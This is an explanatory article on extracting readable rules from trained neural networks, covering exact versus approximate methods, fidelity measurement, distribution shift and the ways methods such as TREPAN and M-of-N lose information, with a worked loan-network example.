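# Approximate and exact knowledge extraction from neural networks

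## Knowledge extraction and its two aims

Knowledge extraction turns what a trained neural network has learned into a description that a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Work then slowed, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded, and has picked up again with deep learning. For anyone who means to rely on the description, the most important difference between methods is whether the description always agrees with the network or only most of the time.

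### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a function built from many arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers between them contain hidden units. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. The weights and constants then stay fixed, and they contain whatever the network has learned.

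ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a very common activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so for any input a ReLU unit is either on or off.

A small invented network makes this concrete. It decides on loans from two facts about the applicant, x1 and x2, each a number between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and computes

score = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5

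The network accepts the application when the score is at least 0. Its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned through training.

The list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is known, the ReLUs drop out of the formula, because each one either passes its sum along or contributes nothing. What remains is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region, and the loan network has four:

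| First unit (on when x1 + x2 > 1) | Second unit (on when x1 > x2) | Score | The network accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 − 1.5 | x1 ≥ 0.75 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 − 0.5 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 |
| off | off | −0.5 | never |

Those four lines describe the network completely, but this kind of description does not scale well. Each added hidden unit doubles the number of conceivable patterns, although many of them fit no input.

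*Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) gives several reasons why it is hard to understand a network by reading its weights. One is that a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of parameters, and large ones now have billions. Another is that the effect of one input depends on the others. Even the loan network has this problem. For an applicant with x1 = 0.6, the score is 0.1 when x2 is 0, and the network accepts. When x2 is 0.5, the score falls to −0.3 and the network refuses. When x2 is 1, the score is 0.1 again and the network accepts. So we can't say in general whether a higher x2 helps, even though we can see both of the weights on x2 (1 and −1).

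The remaining reason is that hidden units rarely represent anything a person would recognise. Networks learn distributed representations, in which a meaningful feature is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit contributes to many features. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, suggest that this may be the main reason extraction has proved so hard.

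### Translating a network into a rule language

An extraction method maps a trained network, the target network, to an extracted model written in some rule language, which defines the kinds of statement the model may use. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of the field, gives the broadest definition. It requires the extracted model to reflect the network's behaviour "with high fidelity", where fidelity is roughly how often the two give the same answer, and to work as a predictor in its own right. If the network sorts images into classes, a person or program should be able to sort the same images using the extracted rules.

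The output language strongly affects what an extraction method can achieve. Propositional rules combine conditions on single inputs with "and", "or" and "not", as in "x1 is at least 0.75 and x2 is below 0.2". M-of-N rules require at least M of N listed conditions to hold, so one rule can replace many conjunctions. Fuzzy rules let a condition be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Oblique rules test a weighted sum of several inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Rule lists, decision trees and decision tables are mostly different layouts for the same content, and Ciatto and colleagues show how to convert one into another. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, an early survey by Baron, also covers automata as an alternative to rules. Automata are machines with states and transitions between them, and they suit networks that recognise sequences.

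Craven and Shavlik work through an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has five yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and a single output unit that fires when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0

Three rules describe when the unit fires: x1, x2 and x3 are all true; x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false; or x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. Under the second rule, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the other two inputs, x3 and x4, cannot lower it, so the unit always fires. Without the condition on x5, the sum could fall as low as −3, and the unit would not always fire. The network fires on eight of the 32 possible inputs, and the three rules pick out exactly those eight.

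So exact extraction is possible, and in this example the result is short. As Craven and Shavlik point out, any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes can be described exactly by finitely many if-then rules, because it has finitely many possible inputs. But the description may need a very large number of rules, since 30 yes-or-no inputs already give more than a billion cases.

### Querying the network or opening it up

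The vocabulary for sorting these methods goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which compared them on five points: the language of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, how well it carries over to other kinds of network, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. Later work kept the second point, which the survey named translucency. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which describes an extraction system, still sorts earlier methods by it.

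Pedagogical methods only query the network. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit a readable model to the pairs. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It uses queries to grow a decision tree that, in their words, "approximates the concept represented by a given network". Applied to the loan network, such a method would query it on a few thousand applicants without examining the two hidden units.

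Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combine them into rules that give the network's output in terms of its inputs. For the loan network, the first unit's rule would be "the first unit is on when x1 + x2 exceeds 1".

The 1995 survey also had a class for mixed methods, which it called eclectic. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the survey's definition of these as methods that use knowledge of the architecture or the weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". Ciatto and colleagues drop this class and count any method that inspects the network's parameters, even partially, as decompositional.

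Examining a network's internals does not guarantee an exact result. CRED, a decompositional method that El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, fits decision trees to the behaviour of individual units, so it approximates at every unit instead of once for the whole network. Conversely, a method that only queries the network would be exact on Craven and Shavlik's five-input example if it queried all 32 cases.

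Andrews and colleagues used four measures of rule quality, which *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) sets out for decision trees. Accuracy is how often the rules give the true answer. Fidelity is how often they give the network's answer, right or wrong. Consistency is whether rules from separate training sessions classify test examples alike. Comprehensibility is whether a person can follow the rules, and researchers usually measure it by size, such as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. None of the four requires the rules to be equivalent to the network. Fidelity comes closest, but it is a percentage over test examples, so rules with a perfect score may still differ from the network on other inputs.

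### A simpler system or an exact one

Extraction aims to produce a description that people can understand and that is true of the network. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) wrote that when these aims conflict, a method can either return a simpler system that approximates the network or describe the network exactly. An exact description is as complex as the network itself. They chose exactness, and their method translates the network into fuzzy rules.

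A simple approximate rule for the loan network is to accept applicants whose x1 is at least 0.75 and refuse the rest. The rule is short, uses only one input, and matches the network on most applicants, but it refuses the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, whom the network accepts. The table of four regions above is exact, but it is harder to read and adds little to the original formula.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez turn the conflict into a number that a program can minimise. They score each candidate rule R by

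L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R)

where E is the share of tested inputs on which the rule and the network disagree, C measures how long the rule is when written out in full, and β sets the price of length. For one hidden unit of an image classifier, the most complex rule they extracted was a 5-of-13 rule with a reported error of 0.025%. A mild penalty on complexity gave a 3-of-4 rule at 0.043%, and a heavy one left a single condition at 0.13%. Setting β to zero removes the pressure towards short rules but doesn't guarantee an exact one, since the best M-of-N rule may still be wrong somewhere.

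The choice that Castro and colleagues describe usually applies to large networks, but there are exceptions. An exact description can be much simpler than the original if the original was needlessly complicated. Ciatto and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables, where a decision table with eight entries reduces without loss to "if Y then A, else if X and Z then C, else B". Some trained networks may also be simplifiable in this way, but this can't be assumed, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez warn that an exact set of rules may be too long for anyone to understand.

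### How many methods approximate

Researchers commonly say that nearly all extraction methods are approximate. The most direct support comes from El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who examined 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. They conclude that the "great majority" are proxies, simpler models that stand in for the network or its individual units.

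Ciatto and colleagues' review is broader, covering 132 extraction methods, some of them for other kinds of machine-learning model. It doesn't classify methods as exact or approximate, so it provides only an indirect test of the claim. Its table lists 57 pedagogical methods, 74 decompositional ones and one that is unclear. The 57 include general-purpose tree and rule learners from the 1980s, which become extraction methods when trained on a network's outputs instead of the true labels. A method that uses only a network's answers to a sample of queries has no general way to guarantee that its result matches the network on other inputs.

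Of the 132 methods, about 98 produce propositional rules, 24 fuzzy rules and 8 M-of-N rules, and only 6 allow oblique tests (a few methods appear under more than one heading). In the loan network, part of the border between acceptance and refusal runs along the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1.5. Thresholds on single inputs can only make vertical or horizontal cuts, so a finite list of them can approximate a slanted line with a staircase but never match it exactly. Slanted borders are common in ReLU networks with continuous inputs, so most of the methods could not be exact for those networks, however well they searched. This limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no inputs, where propositional rules can be exact, or to fuzzy rules, which Castro and colleagues used for an exact translation.

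*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and reports fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules on one standard dataset and 99.9% with 31 rules on another. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the best network is 96.3% accurate and the rules extracted from it are 94% accurate. If both figures come from the same examples, the rules must disagree with the network on at least 2.3% of them.

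*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further, claiming that extracting rules after training brings an "irreducible fidelity gap", but Craven and Shavlik's three rules show that this claim is too strong. The paper instead proposes a network whose units are logical formulas, so the rules can be read off without loss if every unit meets a certain condition. Otherwise, the method uses an approximation with a measured bound.

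The reviews may also undercount exact methods. Ciatto and colleagues took the first two pages of results for each search, followed up the references in earlier surveys, and acknowledge that they may have missed work that goes by other names. Their table omits the 2002 paper by Castro, Mantas and Benítez and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which converts networks exactly into decision trees with oblique tests. Even with a handful of additions like these, approximate methods would still far outnumber exact ones. It is fair to say that nearly all published methods are approximate, but nobody has counted the proportion.

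## Fidelity: what agreement with the network measures

Fidelity is the probability that the extracted model and the target network give the same answer on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. If N(x) is the network's answer to input x, R(x) is the extracted model's answer and μ is the distribution, then

fidelity = P(R(x) = N(x)), with x drawn from μ

Researchers rarely specify μ. They usually measure fidelity on test examples, as Zhou notes in *Rule Extraction* (2004), so the test set stands in for μ, whether or not it resembles the inputs that matter.

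Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares R(x) with the true answer, because researchers compute both on the same test examples. Take an applicant who would repay a loan, so that the right answer is to accept:

| Network | Rule | Counts towards the rule's accuracy | Counts towards its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | yes | yes |
| accepts | refuses | no | no |
| refuses | refuses | no | yes |
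| refuses | accepts | yes | no |

When the network refuses an applicant who would repay, a rule gains fidelity by copying the mistake and loses fidelity by correcting it. The same four cases arise for an applicant who would default, with approval and refusal swapped.

### The loan rule under different inputs

The simple rule for the loan network was to accept an applicant if x1 is at least 0.75. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that an applicant belongs to a given group is then that group's area in the unit square.

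The network accepts an area of 0.3125. Of this, 0.1875 comes from the region where both hidden units are on, and 0.0625 from each of the two regions where only one is on. The rule accepts an area of 0.25, all of which the network also accepts. They disagree only on the remaining 0.0625, so the rule's fidelity is 1 − 0.0625 = 93.75%.

The rule wrongly refuses one in five of the applicants whom the network accepts, since 0.0625 is a fifth of 0.3125. Fidelity is still high overall because the network refuses most applicants, and those cases are easy to match. A rule that refuses everyone would have a fidelity of 68.75%.

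One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each of the network's answers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this variant for data in which some classes are much more common than others. The loan rule scores 80% on the network's acceptances and 100% on its refusals. Another remedy is to compare the rule with a trivial one. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses

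skill = 1 − (disagreement of the extracted model) / (disagreement of a reference model)

The loan rule's skill is 1 − 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.8 when the reference is "refuse everyone". A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the rule does no better than the reference.

The disagreements lie in two small triangles. One has its corners at (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0) and (0.75, 0.25), and the other is its mirror image at the top of the square. Fidelity falls if more applicants come from these triangles, even though the rule and the network stay the same. If a share q of applicants come from the triangles and the rest are spread evenly over the whole square, fidelity is 0.9375·(1 − q), which is about 9% when q is 0.9 and approaches zero as q approaches 1. If a lender's applicants all have x1 between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 below 0.1, the rule refuses every one of them, although the network accepts them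 all.

Correlated inputs can cause a similar failure even when no individual value is unusual. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal. The network outputs yes when x2 is at least 0, and the explanation outputs yes when x1 is at least 0. The explanation has perfect fidelity even though it uses the wrong input. If the inputs become independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, fidelity drops to 50%. If x1 becomes the negative of x2, the explanation disagrees with the network except when both inputs are zero.

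Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that people often want explanations in order to predict what a model will do when the data change, for example when a hospital adopts a model built on another hospital's patients. Their method therefore fits the explanation to minimize its worst-case error over a set of possible shifts in the inputs. For numerical outputs, if the largest error within the permitted shifts averages at most ε, then the effects of changing a single input by a permitted amount on the explanation and on the model differ by at most 2ε on average. In the example above, the explanation would fail this test, because changing x2 alone affects only the network. The guarantee depends on choosing the right set of shifts.

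### What a test sample can establish

Nobody can work out the areas by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs. If the true fidelity is 93.75%, an estimate from 1,000 independent inputs will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of it.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 inputs show no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.003. A disagreement rate above about 0.3% would therefore produce no disagreements in the sample less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

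If n random samples show no disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such samples, and no number of random samples brings it to zero. Decision equivalence, which means agreement on every possible input, needs a different kind of evidence.

The bound is also weaker for any subgroup. With uniform inputs, the network would accept only about 312 of the 1,000 loan applicants, so a sample with no disagreements limits the disagreement rate among acceptances to about 1%. The bound also depends on how the analyst chose the rule. If they tried 100 candidate rules on the same 1,000 inputs and kept one with no disagreements, that rule may have matched the network on all of them by chance. Allowing for the 100 attempts raises the bound to about 0.8%.

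More samples can't make up for the wrong distribution. The loan network and the rule both refuse everyone with x1 below 0.5. If a bank's past applicants all fell in that range, testing on a million of them would still miss the two triangles where the network and the rule disagree.

### Numerical outputs and single inputs

When a network returns a number, requiring exactly the same answer is usually too strict, since a good approximation may be off by a tiny amount everywhere. Burger uses the average squared difference instead:

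D = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], with x drawn from μ

Here f(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the output of a surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate it), and E is the average over μ. A smaller D means higher fidelity. Its size depends on the units of the output, so Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, divides it by the variance of the network's outputs:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

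R² between the surrogate's outputs and the network's equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the network's average output. It depends on the input distribution as much as percentage agreement does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices from data covering the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 on that range and 0.29 on the lowest tenth of incomes.

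Comparing probabilities can also reveal differences that class labels hide. Burger notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the label "yes". For classifiers with many classes, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measure both how often the top answers match and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021).

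When an explanation covers only one input and its surroundings, the formulas stay the same, but μ becomes a distribution over nearby inputs. The loan rule's fidelity is 93.75% over the whole square but zero near an applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.05, because the network accepts that applicant and all very similar ones, while the rule refuses them.

Measured fidelity also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Burger trained a small network on a standard two-class problem with two inputs and picked 50 points close to the border between the classes. Around each point he scattered thousands of samples, fitted a logistic surrogate to the network's outputs, and tested the surrogate on fresh samples. D was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the point, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 0.23 and 0.33 between the surrogate's and the network's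 probabilities. Skill relative to a constant forecast fell from 0.742 to 0.258.

The surrogate was therefore least faithful at the place it was supposed to explain. This barely affects the overall score, which averages over all the samples, because only about 4% of them fall within 0.3 of the centre with the spread that Burger used.

Artificial samples may also describe people who could not exist. Burger applied the same kind of random scatter to five numerical features from US census records. Nearly 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Keeping the correlations between features did not help. A fidelity score computed on such records mostly measures agreement with the network on records that could not occur.

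### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou argued that extraction methods often cannot achieve both high fidelity and high accuracy. When the network gets a test input wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they match its answer and fidelity if they give the right one. Researchers had often reported extracted rules that were more accurate than the original network, and Zhou pointed out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% must lower their accuracy to the network's.

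Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, because on all other inputs copying the network gives the right answer. The accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by at most the rate at which the two disagree, so rules with 98% fidelity have an accuracy within two percentage points of the network's. If the network is 96% accurate, perfectly accurate rules have 96% fidelity. Zhou's dilemma is therefore mild for a very accurate network and grows more severe as the network's accuracy falls.

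Zhou separated two goals that the field had mixed together. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to find accurate, readable rules, which need not match the network. Zhou considered this the field's main goal. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to show how the network works. For this second goal, Zhou would drop accuracy from the criteria, and rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they misdescribe it. The second goal matters more to an auditor looking for a network's mistakes, since rules that correct the mistakes also hide them. Circuits extracted from language models can hide mistakes in the same way.

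Stanton and colleagues found the same tension in distillation, which trains one network (the student) to copy another (the teacher). A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it sometimes disagrees with it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. As they added training images, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks and considerably more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

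Even with the extra images, agreement stayed far below the 99% that the same procedure reached on simple handwritten digits. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports agreement below 100% in every experiment where a student copied a teacher of the same kind. So even if a rule language can express the network exactly, fitting rules to the network's outputs may not find that exact description.

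A surrogate with high fidelity can also lose the accuracy that made the network useful. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, and it explained 87% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs had an R² of 0.92 with the network but explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, so the ordinary linear model was the better simple predictor.

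Two models may also agree often because both are good at the task. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best and worst can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the best and the middle one must agree on at least 70%, although none has copied another. To measure how much agreement comes from copying, they train a second student on a different teacher and check how often it agrees with the first teacher. The first student's agreement with the first teacher is evidence of copying only to the extent that it exceeds this level.

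Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a similar effect between language models. They gave Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts and recorded how strongly each model favoured yes over no. Across all the questions, the squared correlation between the two models' preferences was 0.66. When the questions were split by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other, so much of the overall agreement came from both models favouring the correct answer.

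The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time to see which sentences the answers depended on. Across all pairs of the eleven models they tested, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about readable stand-ins for language models, because two networks can produce the same output through different internal algorithms.

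### Outside the training distribution

In 2023 Friedman and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of a network stay faithful to it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on controlled tasks with separate tests for inputs that differ systematically from the training data. One task used Dyck languages, strings of brackets that open and close in the right order, and another was completing computer code.

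They then simplified the trained models with common interpretability tools. Singular value decomposition compresses a model's internal representations by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, and clustering replaces similar representations with a single typical one. Finally, they compared each simplified model's behaviour with the original's.

The simplified models were consistently more faithful on inputs like the training data than on the systematically different ones. In some cases the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version generalised better, which is also a failure of fidelity, even though it would count as an improvement in accuracy. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to large language models. But the experiments show that high fidelity on familiar inputs doesn't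 guarantee high fidelity on other inputs.

Later studies, though not direct replications, have found related problems with other tools. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are small parts of a language model that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They wrote several variants of each task and checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. The two circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. In a task that involved recalling an item from a list, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, where 1 means a full match with the model.

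*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. In a small test network, the error of such a tool grew steadily as the inputs moved further from those it was fitted on. Realigning the features using about 2,000 examples of activity on the new inputs repaired much of the damage. For GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to induce false statements, this cut the change in the model's prediction loss from 0.0473 to 0.0014. The repair requires knowing what the new inputs look like, which analysts often don't know.

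There is also some evidence that a network's internals can reveal what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well: a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires a valid order. Every model was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind, so the counting rule had at least 99% fidelity to every model.

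The rules give different answers on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. Some models accepted such strings and others rejected them. For a model that rejects them all, the counting rule's fidelity falls from at least 99% to zero on these strings.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns, which show how much weight the model gives to each symbol. They needed only the patterns on ordinary strings, where the rules give the same outputs. However, the patterns did not always show how the model reached its answer. When the researchers disabled the components that produced these patterns, some turned out to have been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the model would follow it.

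## Where extraction methods lose information

An extracted model can disagree with its target network for several reasons, each with a different remedy. More computation reduces some losses of information, but it can't remove those that come from the kind of description the method produces.

| Source of loss | How it arises | What more computation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finite querying | The method uses the network's answers on only some inputs | Shrink the loss, or remove it if there are few enough inputs to query them all |
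| Rounding | Similar weights become equal, and partly active units count as on or off | Little, unless the method rounds more finely and accepts longer rules |
| Truncated search | The method returns the best rule it tried, and a better one may exist | Remove the loss, though the cost can grow exponentially |
| Weak rule language | No rule of the permitted kind matches the network | Shrink the loss by adding rules, but never to zero |
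| Local fitting | A model fitted around one input is too simple for the neighbourhood | Nothing, unless the neighbourhood shrinks or the model changes |
| Accumulation | Errors in one layer feed into the next | Only as much as it reduces the errors in each layer |

Most methods combine several of these, so a single fidelity figure rarely shows how much each one contributes.

### Too few queries

TREPAN, the tree-growing method of Craven and Shavlik, uses the network as an oracle that can label any input. It starts by replacing the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then grows a decision tree one node at a time, always splitting the node with the largest value of

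reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the node matches the network. A node that receives 20% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. It takes priority over a node that receives 2% of inputs and matches on half of them, which scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Ordinary tree learners have little data deep in the tree, because every split divides the training examples further. TREPAN adds artificial inputs so that it has at least 1,000 inputs whenever it chooses a test. To create one, it draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests that lead to the node. The network then labels the input. TREPAN looks for the best test on a single feature and tries to extend it into an M-of-N test by adding conditions one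 at a time.

A node becomes a leaf when the network gives the same answer for almost all inputs that reach it, and the leaf then gives a single answer for all of them. In the experiments, this required a more than 95% chance that the most common answer covered at least 95% of the node's inputs. Each tree was also limited to 15 tests in total.

TREPAN's leaf condition is fairly loose. A run of 59 identical answers is enough to meet it, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the network gives a different answer on 1% of a node's inputs, such a run still occurs about 55% of the time. TREPAN would then make the node a leaf and miss the exceptions.

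On test examples, the trees agreed with their networks 95.9% of the time for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for promoters, which are stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. A later version of TREPAN considered 10,000 inputs per decision, allowed 31 tests and searched more widely for each test. Fidelity rose on all four problems, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) used a similar method on an artificial problem and also found that fidelity increased with the number of new inputs.

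More queries can lower the fidelity of the extracted model. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it creates queries, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice. On a telephone-fault problem whose features depended heavily on one another, its fidelity was 89.3%, but rose above 95% when TREPAN used only the training examples.

### Rounded weights and activations

The M-of-N method examines the weights instead of querying the network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, designed it for networks with logistic units, whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The method treats every unit as fully on or fully off. A unit is then on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold, and the method turns this condition into a rule in six steps:

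1. Group incoming links whose weights are close together.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that can never change whether the unit is on, along with groups that no training example needs for a correct classification.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, to repair some of the damage.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
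6. Where possible, replace the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules.

Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven incoming links. After averaging, four have a weight of 1.1 and three have a weight of 6.1. The result is a 2-of-3 rule on the three heavy links, which implies a threshold between 10.5 and 12.2. With one heavy link active, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, so the unit stays off. With two, the total is at least 12.2, so the unit turns on. The four light links never affect whether the unit turns on, so deleting them loses no information.

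Treating units as on or off can do more harm. Suppose a unit turns on when the activations of two hidden units add up to more than 1.5, and both activations are 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, so the unit should stay off. Rounding both activations to 1 gives a sum of 2 and turns it on.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. They built each network from hand-written rules before training it, which helps the method because the weights then start out in clusters. On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, the points where cells cut out surplus DNA.

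The rules agreed with the network much less often where the network was wrong. They reproduced only 10% of its mistakes on promoters and 31% on splice junctions. The promoter problem has two possible answers, so the rules must have given the right answer for the other 90%.

Towell and Shavlik attribute most disagreements between the extracted rules and the network to the combined effect of low-weight links that the rules leave out. Twenty missing links with a weight of 0.1 each can shift a unit's total by 2, even though each link looks negligible. Similar losses occur when a method clusters the internal states of a recurrent network to obtain an automaton, or when a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activity from a limited set of features.

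### Searches that stop early

Towell and Shavlik compared M-of-N with SUBSET, their version of an older approach that looks for sets of links strong enough to turn a unit on. A complete search would be exact for on-or-off units, but each extra link doubles the number of sets to check. SUBSET therefore stops after a fixed number of rules per unit. With about 300 rules per problem, it agreed with the networks 86% of the time on splice junctions and 87% on promoters. Higher limits would have brought it closer to the networks, but with many more rules.

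Odense and d'Avila Garcez shorten the search in another way. Their method splits each hidden unit's activations into high and low at the threshold that gives the most information about the network's output, then chooses a threshold for each of the unit's inputs. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only M-of-N rules built from the first input, the first two, the first three and so on. For a unit with 128 inputs, this leaves 8,256 rules to check instead of more than 10^38 possible sets of inputs.

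The shortcut still finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may miss that rule when the inputs are correlated. The method's scoring formula also penalises rules that are long when written out in full. In that form, a 3-of-4 rule has 12 conditions and a 5-of-13 rule has 6,435.

Stronger and weaker penalties give different trade-offs. In this table, complexity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most complex M-of-N rule possible for that number of inputs:

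| Network and layer | Simpler rules: complexity | Simpler rules: agreement | Longer rules: complexity | Longer rules: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings, first hidden layer | 0.031 | 85.4% | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Car ratings, second hidden layer | 0.057 | 98.4% | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| Handwritten digits, final layer | 0.06 | 98.7% | 0.7 | 99.6% |
| Clothing images, final layer | 0.06 | 98.8% | 0.28 | 99.3% |
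| Faces, final layer | 0.024 | 99.9% | 0.03 | 100% |

In the final layers, much simpler rules reduce agreement by less than one percentage point. The paper's text gives an error of 0.013% for the digits network's final layer, but the 98.7% in its table implies 1.3%, so the percent sign is probably a mistake. The first-layer errors quoted earlier may contain the same mistake, in which case they should be 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%.

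The layer before the final one was much harder to describe in the digits networks trained end to end, and allowing longer rules didn't solve the problem. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave open whether a better search would help. They suspect that many of the layer's inputs are each too weak to be included in a rule but have a large effect together, much as Towell and Shavlik had found.

Comparing the results with those of CORELS, a program that finds optimal lists of rules within set limits, gives a rough idea of how much information the shortcut loses. On the first layer of the car network, CORELS reached 93.4% agreement, and M-of-N rules of similar complexity reached 90.3%. Part of the difference may come from the rule language, since CORELS can combine several rules in a list. CORELS ran out of memory on a network for promoters with only 25 hidden units.

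*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for decision trees, which is to run optimal-tree solvers on the network's outputs instead of the true labels. If the solver finishes, this would remove the loss that comes from growing the tree one split at a time, but the tree would be optimal only for the inputs supplied and the tests allowed.

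### Rule languages that are too weak

In the loan network, the border between acceptance and refusal has a vertical part at x1 = 0.75 and two slanted edges. The lower edge runs from (0.5, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) and the upper one from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 1). Rules that compare one input at a time with a threshold can match the vertical part exactly, but they can only approximate each slanted edge with a staircase.

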